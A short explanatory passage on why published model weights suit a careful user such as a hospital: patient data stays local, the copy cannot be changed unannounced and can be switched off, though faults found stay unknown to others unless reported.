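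Published weights have advantages for a careful user. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can follow every step described above without sending patients' notes to an outside company. The developer cannot update the hospital's copy unannounced, and the hospital can switch it off at any time. But the developer and other hospitals will learn about any faults the hospital finds only if it tells them.
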